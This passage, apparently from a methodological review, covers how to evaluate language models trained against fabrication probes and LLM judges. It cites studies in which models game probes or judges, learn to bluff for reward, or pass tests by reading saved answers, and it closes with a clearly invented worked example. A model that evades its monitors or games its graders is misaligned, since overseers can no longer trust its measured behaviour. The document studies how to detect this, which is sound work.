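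Before training, about 23% of replies were toxic. DPO with probes reduced this share and left the probes accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features that the probes detect. A simpler explanation is that the probes scored the replies before training, so changing the model's activations during training could not improve those scores.

The fine-tuning penalty acted directly on the activations, and the training probes became slightly less accurate. Refitted probes did about as well as probes on the model trained without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that using ten probes is largely unnecessary if the developer can refit one after fine-tuning. They believe fine-tuning made the scores smaller without changing their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. A change that preserves the order leaves AUROC the same, so this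 could explain why AUROC stayed high, but not why it fell at all.

Surprisingly, the held-out and refitted probes had their lowest AUROCs after DPO with the text classifier, which involved no probes. Researchers have also found elsewhere that training against one kind of detector can weaken a held-out detector of another kind. Here, the labels may partly explain the result. The same classifier chose the preference pairs and labelled the test replies, so if the model had learned to fool it, a probe that correctly detected the toxicity it missed would have scored lower. Toxic replies were also rarer after this training. A sample of 500 replies, the size used for the original probes, would contain only about 55 toxic ones, which makes it harder to fit a good new probe.

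The differences in toxicity are also uncertain. With 100 test prompts and one training run per method, the fall from 23% to 14% has a 95% interval of roughly ±11 points.

### Training through the probe

Fel and colleagues found that the original probe was damaged much more when training adjusted the activations directly through it. Their first experiment used a version of the Countdown game in which the prompt forbade Qwen3.5-9B to open a file containing the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalising the score of a probe for this behaviour almost stopped the model from opening the file, whether or not training adjusted the activations through the probe.

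The team then had the trained models read saved transcripts from the base model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of s and 1 − f, where chance is 0.5. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training had adjusted the activations through it, but only to 0.87–0.90 under the other methods. Refitted probes scored 0.97 to 0.98.

The model really had stopped opening the file, so the original probe's failure was not a sign of gaming. However, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so we can't tell from these figures whether the probe's scores had shifted or had stopped separating the classes.

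A second experiment, on harmful answers from Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, used AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold and so can distinguish a badly placed threshold from a probe that ranks answers worse. Within 50 updates of training through a probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, so a new threshold would not have repaired it. Refitted probes recovered 0.84 to 0.86. The original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86 when its score was used only as a reward. After 400 updates of training through the probe on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. These results come from one run per setting.

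Fel and colleagues were testing a method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026). That paper compared frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Updated probes produced much less harmful models. In a separate experiment on honesty, updated probes raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

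Refitted probes worked well on the models trained with updated probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. This supports the title's claim about monitorability if the evaluator is willing to refit the probe, but Fel and colleagues' results show that the claim does not hold for the original probe.

Libon and colleagues found that refitted probes could still detect harmfulness in the models trained with frozen probes, which had remained harmful. A high AUROC from a refitted probe shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not which kind it now writes. Likewise, a refitted factuality probe could have a high AUROC on a model that fabricates as often as it did before training.

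### A frozen probe on models that learned to bluff

Probe scores can also shift a lot when the reward doesn't depend on the probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model earned a reward b for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. It earned r for claiming that the conclusion does not follow, but only if it also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list.

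When a puzzle's conclusion does not follow, an honest answer gets a reward of r if the model produces an acceptable list, which happens with probability p. The average reward for honesty is therefore pr, while the reward for bluffing that the conclusion follows is b. When pr was well below b, the model learned to claim that the conclusion followed in nearly every puzzle.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe on the base model's activations before this training, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the models' activations still distinguished between puzzles whose conclusions followed and those whose conclusions did not. But the probe's scores had shifted, and at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusions did not follow.

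The claim that the conclusion follows is false on exactly those puzzles, so the probe's sensitivity to that false claim had dropped to between 2% and 45%. In models that had stayed honest, the original threshold was still 91% to 99.6% accurate. An evaluator using that threshold would have had the least warning about the models that bluffed most.

The puzzles have exact answers, so mistaken labels cannot explain this result, but it comes from one small model and one artificial task. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a similar result by Shi and colleagues. Fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", but probes fitted on the base models still separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

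### When the direction rotates

Bottman and Oblomkov contrast their result with Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which found that the direction a probe reads can rotate during reinforcement learning. Nabi compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that others had trained on mathematics. For each model, Nabi fitted probes to distinguish 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions.

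The refitted probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on both models, but the cosine similarity between the old and new probes' weights averaged 0.445 across layers, an angle of about 64°. The difference between the two groups' average activations changed direction by a similar amount, with a cosine of 0.453.

A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence of rotation, because many directions can separate the same data. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples from the same model, and the average cosine between probes was 0.25. The direction between the group averages is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on fitting a classifier. But the result is about types of question rather than truth, and a simple word-frequency classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99.

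The old probe can still work after the direction separating fabricated from true claims has rotated. The gap between the two groups' average scores is w·d, where w is the probe's weights and d is the difference between the groups' average activations. If training adds a component to d at right angles to w, d turns but w·d stays the same. Fel and colleagues observed something like this on Mistral. When rewards were read from a frozen copy of the model, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC only fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Nabi did not test the old probe on the new model's activations, so his study does not show whether it would have failed.

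### A report of hidden learning against a fabrication probe

A 2026 forum report applies the refitting test to fabrication. The team trained Qwen3.6-27B with DPO for 200 steps, preferring answers that scored lower on a fabrication probe and a probe for weak reasoning. The original fabrication probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 throughout, while the AUROC of a probe refitted at each checkpoint rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The team concluded that the model had learned something real in a direction that the original probes could not detect, which is a much stronger conclusion than their data allow.

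Both of those figures are close to chance. To distinguish 0.528 from 0.5 with 95% confidence, a test would need roughly 800 fabricated and 800 correct answers. The smooth rise adds little evidence, because the team tested neighbouring checkpoints, which are nearly the same model, on the same answers. The report describes learning as 2.6 times as fast in the second half of training as in the first, but its figures show a rise of 0.026 in the first half and 0.030 in the second, a ratio of about 1.2.

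The original fabrication probe was already at chance on these answers before training, so the test could not show whether training had damaged it. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model fabricates, so a flat AUROC would not mean that the model had learned nothing. The team tested the model's behaviour on only 25 items per task, which gives an interval of up to about ±20 points.

In the team's first analysis, every checkpoint received exactly the same probe scores. The trained weights had names that the loading code did not expect, so the code silently ignored them and ran the base model each time. The team noticed the error because the scores were identical. To check that the trained weights had loaded, they gave the same input to the base model and a supposedly trained one, and compared the raw scores that each assigned to possible next tokens. The largest difference was 0.000 before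 the fix and 0.654 afterwards. Without this check, an evaluator could easily report that a probe worked just as well after training when they had only tested the base model.

### Comparing the probe with the model's confidence

A probe that still works may be no better than a much simpler measure. Roy and colleagues found that output confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, detected errors better than a probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC was higher by between 0.02 and 0.10. The probes were slightly ahead only in the two smallest models, even though the comparison gave them an advantage by using each probe's best result across five positions in the answer.

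The comparison used 500 short trivia questions, so the ranking could differ for long answers or for probes trained on far more labels. One advantage of confidence is that the evaluator has no weights to refit. But training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so a fixed confidence threshold can fail in the same way as a fixed threshold on a probe's score.

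## How to design the evaluation

The seven steps below begin before training because some parts of an evaluation can't be added afterwards. A probe that has supplied the reward can no longer serve as a held-out measure, and a rule for what counts as gaming means little if the evaluator writes it after seeing the results.

### 1. Train a control on a meaningless reward

The evaluator needs the base model, a model trained against the judge, a model trained against the probe, and a control. The control trains for the same number of steps on the same prompts, but its reward carries no information about factual accuracy. Comparing each trained model with the base model shows the overall effect of training, while comparing it with the control shows the effect of the factuality reward.

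Random rewards can improve a model's performance in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Without a random-reward control, a developer would have attributed the whole 29.1 points to rewarding correct answers.

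Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the Qwen base model did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format. Its starting accuracy was therefore probably underestimated, and almost any training could have raised it by getting the model used to the format. A factuality experiment could have the same problem if the claim extractor makes errors on the base model's answers.

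Random rewards had little effect on Llama or made it worse, so the control must start from the same base model as the other models in the study.

The evaluation also needs several seeds (repeat runs with different random choices). Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave random rewards to a partly trained OLMo-2 model that solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of the gain came from four runs that reached 59% to 77.5% accuracy. At another stage of the model's development, random rewards lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points. Three seeds for each trained model is a sensible minimum, though even three would have given a poor estimate in this experiment. Random rewards are unlikely to teach a model new facts, but they could change how long or how cautious its answers are, which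 would change its fabrication rate.

A control model can be trained on a reward unrelated to its answers, most simply a coin toss. It is better to match the size and spread of the real rewards, because many versions of GRPO scale each update by the spread of rewards within a group of answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used a "yoked" control, which received a paired model's rewards regardless of its own answers. For factuality, the control's eight answers to a prompt could receive the scores of the judge-trained model's eight answers, in random order. If the real reward also has terms for format or length, the control should keep those terms and shuffle only the factuality score.

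*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) used the same idea to test an extra training objective for AI agents, predicting their next observation. With one seed, agents that learned to predict meaningless text succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% for the agent that learned to predict real observations. The benefit apparently came from the extra training itself, not from anything the agents learned about their surroundings.

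### 2. Keep a judge, a probe and people out of training

The held-out judge should come from a different model family than both the training judge and the model being trained, and it should have its own source of evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Training a model against a judge from its own family could therefore favour the mistakes that the two share.

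The evaluation still needs human labels because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even judges of different kinds from different vendors make correlated errors.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers to short questions. Some instructions asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the reply, and others asked whether the reply was factually correct. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, the reference is "George Eliot", and the model replies "George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans". The reply is true, but the reference doesn't support all of it. For most combinations of judge and model, asking about correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones and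 reduced the excess of false alarms. If the judge is asked about support instead, a model could appear to fabricate less just by leaving out true details.

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with a few human labels, but that agreement can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a judge on 15 software directories until its scores exactly matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge agreed on about 41% of the others.

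The task was scoring code quality from 1 to 5, so the figures don't carry over directly to factuality. Only 15 of the 54 directories had human labels. Another model, tuned to match people, labelled the rest, so some of the drop may come from that model's mistakes. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would have been weak evidence, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%. An evaluator should tune the judge on one set of labelled claims and measure its sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) on another.

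The held-out probe needs its own labels too, preferably from people or from the held-out judge. The evaluator should fit this probe to the base model before training starts, and save both probes' weights and thresholds for the tests of drift and lost separation.

### 3. Give every model the same unseen prompts

The test prompts should not be used to train the models, fit the probes or tune the judges. Every model should answer every prompt, so that differences in prompt difficulty aren't mistaken for differences between models. The set should include famous and obscure subjects, because probes tend to miss errors that come from strong but mistaken associations.

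Some prompts should come from kinds of task absent from training, because an evaluation confined to factual questions can miss a decline on other tasks. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only when every sentence in its answer was supported. The share of long factual answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but on creative-writing prompts the model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

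Wahi also recommends planting a few "canary" questions that a model can't pass by answering honestly. If the test has reference answers, the evaluator could make a few of them deliberately wrong. A model that matches the wrong answers has probably seen the answer key. Wahi discovered this kind of cheating when agents passed an impossible test case that someone had included by accident. The agents had scored 100% on 47 cases by reading saved answers, but scored 68.1% without access to those files.

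### 4. Have people label claims from every model

Annotators should label a random sample of claims from each model without knowing which model wrote them or how the instruments classified them. The evaluator can shuffle the models' answers together and remove formatting that reveals the model. These labels measure the change in fabrication directly, and they also provide the separate values of s and f for each model that the correction formula requires.

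The evaluation should check claims from throughout each answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that earlier research found fabrication often becomes more common towards the end of an answer, as errors build on each other. A model that gives shorter answers may therefore have a lower fabrication rate without being more accurate at any given point.

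At least two people should label part of the sample independently. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, one annotator labelled all 900 answers and another labelled 300 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Amatya and colleagues had two people label claims from long answers, and the kappa was only 0.50. Labelling rules that work for short answers may need much more detail for claims from long ones.

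The evaluator could also try to choose the mix of fabricated and true claims that makes the corrected rate most precise. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each to estimate the error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels accordingly. If a is the number of labelled fabrications and b the number of labelled true claims, their variance formula implies that the best ratio is:

a/b = p√(s(1 − s)) / [(1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]

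A plain random sample of claims will usually do, because its mix of fabrications and true claims is close to the best one. For a probe with s = 0.70 and f = 0.10, the best mix of 200 labels is about 101 fabrications and 99 true claims when the true fabrication rate p is 40%, and a random sample would contain about 80 and 120. When p is 10%, the best mix is about 29 and 171, and a random sample would contain about 20 and 180. But with only 20 fabrications, the estimate of s has a 95% interval of about ±20 points. An evaluator who needs to know whether s has changed must label more claims, or take extra ones from a group likely to contain fabrications and weight the results to compensate.

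### 5. Measure what the answers contain

For each model, the evaluator should report the number of true and false claims per answer, answer length in words, the share of questions declined and the share of claims that are relevant. If the model answers from supplied documents, the evaluator should also report the share of copied text, because Pham and colleagues showed that copying alone can raise the reward.

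Counting claims won't show whether an answer includes what the reader needs, so Wang, Yang and colleagues wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question. They scored coverage from 0 to 1, based mostly on the share of required points the answer included.

| Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
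| Rewarded for support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rewarded for support, number of supported sentences and general preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Rewarded for checklist coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

With the mixed reward in the third row, the model made more claims but covered fewer checklist points. An evaluator who counted only claims would have concluded that its answers had become more complete.

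### 6. Take readings throughout training

Gaming can start quickly. In early runs with another model, Wang, Yang and colleagues saw answers become much shorter within a few training steps. A reasonable schedule for a 400-step run is to evaluate checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. The automatic instruments can grade every checkpoint, while people label answers from only the base model and the final checkpoints.

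The evaluator should choose the final checkpoint without looking at the held-out measures. The simplest rule is to use the last step. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking checkpoint will appear about 2.3 points better than it is. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

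Stopping early to protect a score, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did with their usefulness benchmarks, is also a form of selection.

### 7. Write the decision rule before training

The rule should state the main measure, how to calculate it, how large a difference matters and which result leads to which verdict. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a template that also covers invalid outputs, including how many would rule out a model. For factuality, the plan should specify how to count refusals, answers without claims and claims labelled "not enough information", since each choice can change the result.

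A dated public record of the decision rule makes it harder to adjust later. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) logged the models, main measure and decision rule for each comparison before its runs began. It predicted that reward hacking would end up below 2% for one method. The result was 2.19%, which the paper reported as a miss. Without a written threshold, it would have been easy to call that a success.

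Testing several models against several measures also makes it more likely that a result will look significant by chance. Holm's correction addresses this by applying stricter thresholds to the smallest p-values. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies it to every pairwise comparison, not just those a researcher wants to report.

### How many claims people need to label

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in the true fabrication rate from 40% to 36%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For independent claims, the number needed from each model is:

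n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ at 0.40 and p₁ at 0.36, n is 7.85 × 0.4704/0.0016, or about 2,300 claims per model. Detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350 claims per model, and detecting a fall to 38% would take about 9,300.

Claims in the same answer are not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the answer may be wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, which is to multiply the sample size by

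1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of labelled claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If ρ is 0.1 and people label 20 claims per answer, the multiplier is 2.9, and the evaluator needs about 6,700 claims from 335 answers. With five claims per answer, the multiplier is 1.4, and about 3,200 claims from 650 answers are enough. Labelling a few claims from many answers therefore requires much less human work than labelling every claim in a few answers.

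Ignoring this can make results look far too precise. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, so the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a standard error three times too small on a reading test that asked several questions about each passage. A pilot study can estimate ρ for the model and prompts being evaluated.

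Giving every model the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision. In Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, paired comparisons on a public leaderboard needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than unpaired ones. Long answers benefit less, because two models make different claims in response to the same prompt. If γ is the correlation between claims that different models make about the same prompt, the multiplier becomes:

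1 + (k − 1)ρ − kγ

The table assumes that ρ is 0.1 and γ is 0.07.

| Labelled claims per answer | Claims per model, unpaired | Claims per model, paired | Prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 485 |
| 20 | 6,700 | 3,500 | 173 |

Five claims per answer is a good compromise here. It takes about 12% more labels than one claim per answer, but less than a quarter as many prompts.

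Kotawala also warns about a common mistake with sample-size calculators. Several assume separate groups and give the number needed in each. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation, to allow for pairing, gives only half the correct sample size. In one example, this method gave 515 questions when the comparison needed 1,028.

### Resampling by prompt

To compare models, the evaluator can resample whole prompts instead of one model's answers. Each sampled prompt includes every model's answer and all the human and automatic verdicts on the claims in those answers. The evaluator recalculates s, f, the corrected rates and the overstatement from each resample, then takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

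This preserves the pairing. If a hard prompt comes up twice, it counts twice for every model, so it doesn't create a false difference between them.

The interval doesn't show how much the results would vary if the developer trained the models again, so the evaluator should report the results for each training seed separately.

### An invented study

Suppose a developer's base model answers questions from memory, making about 20 claims per answer. The developer trains three seeds each of a judge-trained model, a probe-trained model and a control, and tests all the models on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, people label five claims from the base model's answer and five from an answer by a randomly chosen seed of each kind of trained model, for a total of 10,000 claims.

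Before training, the developer writes down this rule:

- **Improvement:** the human-labelled fabrication rate is lower than the control's, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
- **Gaming:** the overstatement, with human labels as the held-out measure, has a 95% interval entirely above zero. If the whole interval is below five points, the verdict is "no large overstatement". Otherwise it is "unresolved".
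- **Content:** the number of true claims per answer falls by no more than 10% from the base model, and refusals rise by no more than five points. A model that fails this test can't count as a success, whatever its fabrication rate.

The developer also checks that the study could reach each of the possible verdicts. For the judge, the interval around the estimated overstatement should be about ±3.2 points, so the study can rule out an overstatement of five points only if the estimate is below 1.8 points. A limit of three points would have been almost impossible to meet.

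The table shows fabrication rates at the last step. The automatic readings are corrected using each instrument's error rates on the base model, so any change in those rates will show up as overstatement.

| Model | Training judge | Training probe | Held-out judge | Held-out probe | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Control | 39.2% | 37.3% | 38.6% | 38.9% | 39.0% |
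| Judge-trained | 27.3% | 34.5% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| Probe-trained | 38.4% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 38.0% |

| Model | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Questions declined | Relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.0 | 8.0 | 3% | 91% |
| Control | 12.0 | 7.7 | 3% | 90% |
| Judge-trained | 11.2 | 5.8 | 6% | 88% |
| Probe-trained | 12.6 | 7.8 | 2% | 90% |

The judge-trained model really improved, with a human-labelled fabrication rate 5.0 points (±2.8) below the control's. It also passes the content test, since it makes about 7% fewer true claims than the base model and declines questions three percentage points more often. The three seeds have fabrication rates of 32.9%, 34.2% and 34.9%, each with an interval of about ±4 points, so the differences between them could easily be chance.

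The model also gamed the judge. The training judge's corrected fabrication rate fell by 12.7 points but the human-labelled rate fell by only 6.0, so the judge overstated the improvement by 6.7 ± 3.2 points. Measured against the human labels, the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.82 and its false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.06. With a true fabrication rate of 34%, those changes lower the raw rate by 0.34 × 8 + 0.66 × 4, or about 5.4 points. The correction divides this by the original sensitivity minus the original false-positive rate, 0.80, which gives the 6.7 points. About half of the overstatement therefore came from missed fabrications and half from fewer false alarms.

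If the developer had relied on the held-out judge instead of people, they would have estimated the overstatement at only 3.8 points, because that judge had become more lenient too. The held-out probe would have given an estimate of 6.3 points, close to the human result.

The probe-trained model shows gaming with no demonstrated improvement. Its human-labelled rate is 1.0 ± 2.8 points below the control's, while the training probe's corrected rate fell by 15.5 points from the base model. The overstatement is 13.5 ± 3.7 points. The held-out probe's rate also fell much further than the human-labelled rate, so agreement between the two probes would have been falsely reassuring.

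The training probe overstated the control's improvement by 1.7 points, even though the control's reward did not depend on the probe. This suggests that a little of the overstatement would have happened with any reward. The 1.7 points could be drift or chance, but they are far too few to explain the 13.5 points. Testing with the base model's activations and a refitted probe would then show whether the text or the representations had changed.

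The developer can report that training against the judge lowered the fabrication rate by about 6 points, which is 5 points more than training with a meaningless reward did. The developer should not report the judge's figure of 12.7 points as the result.

### A cheaper version

The invented study needs labels for claims from 2,000 answers. At the earlier estimate of about $4 per answer, that would cost roughly $8,000, in addition to the cost of nine training runs. A developer with much less money can compare one trained model with its base model on 200 new prompts, using one seed and no control. The developer grades all 400 answers with the training measure and with a held-out judge from another model family, and people label one random claim from each answer. This smaller evaluation should still include the content measures, which cost little.

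With so many fewer labels, the interval widens to about ±9 points for the human-labelled change and about ±10 points for the overstatement. The evaluation would probably detect the probe-trained model's 13.5-point overstatement but miss the judge-trained model's 6.7-point overstatement. It would usually miss the judge-trained model's real improvement too, because it could reliably detect only a fall of at least 13 or 14 points.

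Without a control, the developer can't tell how much of a real improvement came from the factuality reward rather than from training in general. A result from a single seed applies to that trained model, not to the method. If the interval for the overstatement includes zero, the developer can report only that the test found no gross gaming, even if the training judge and the held-out judge agree.
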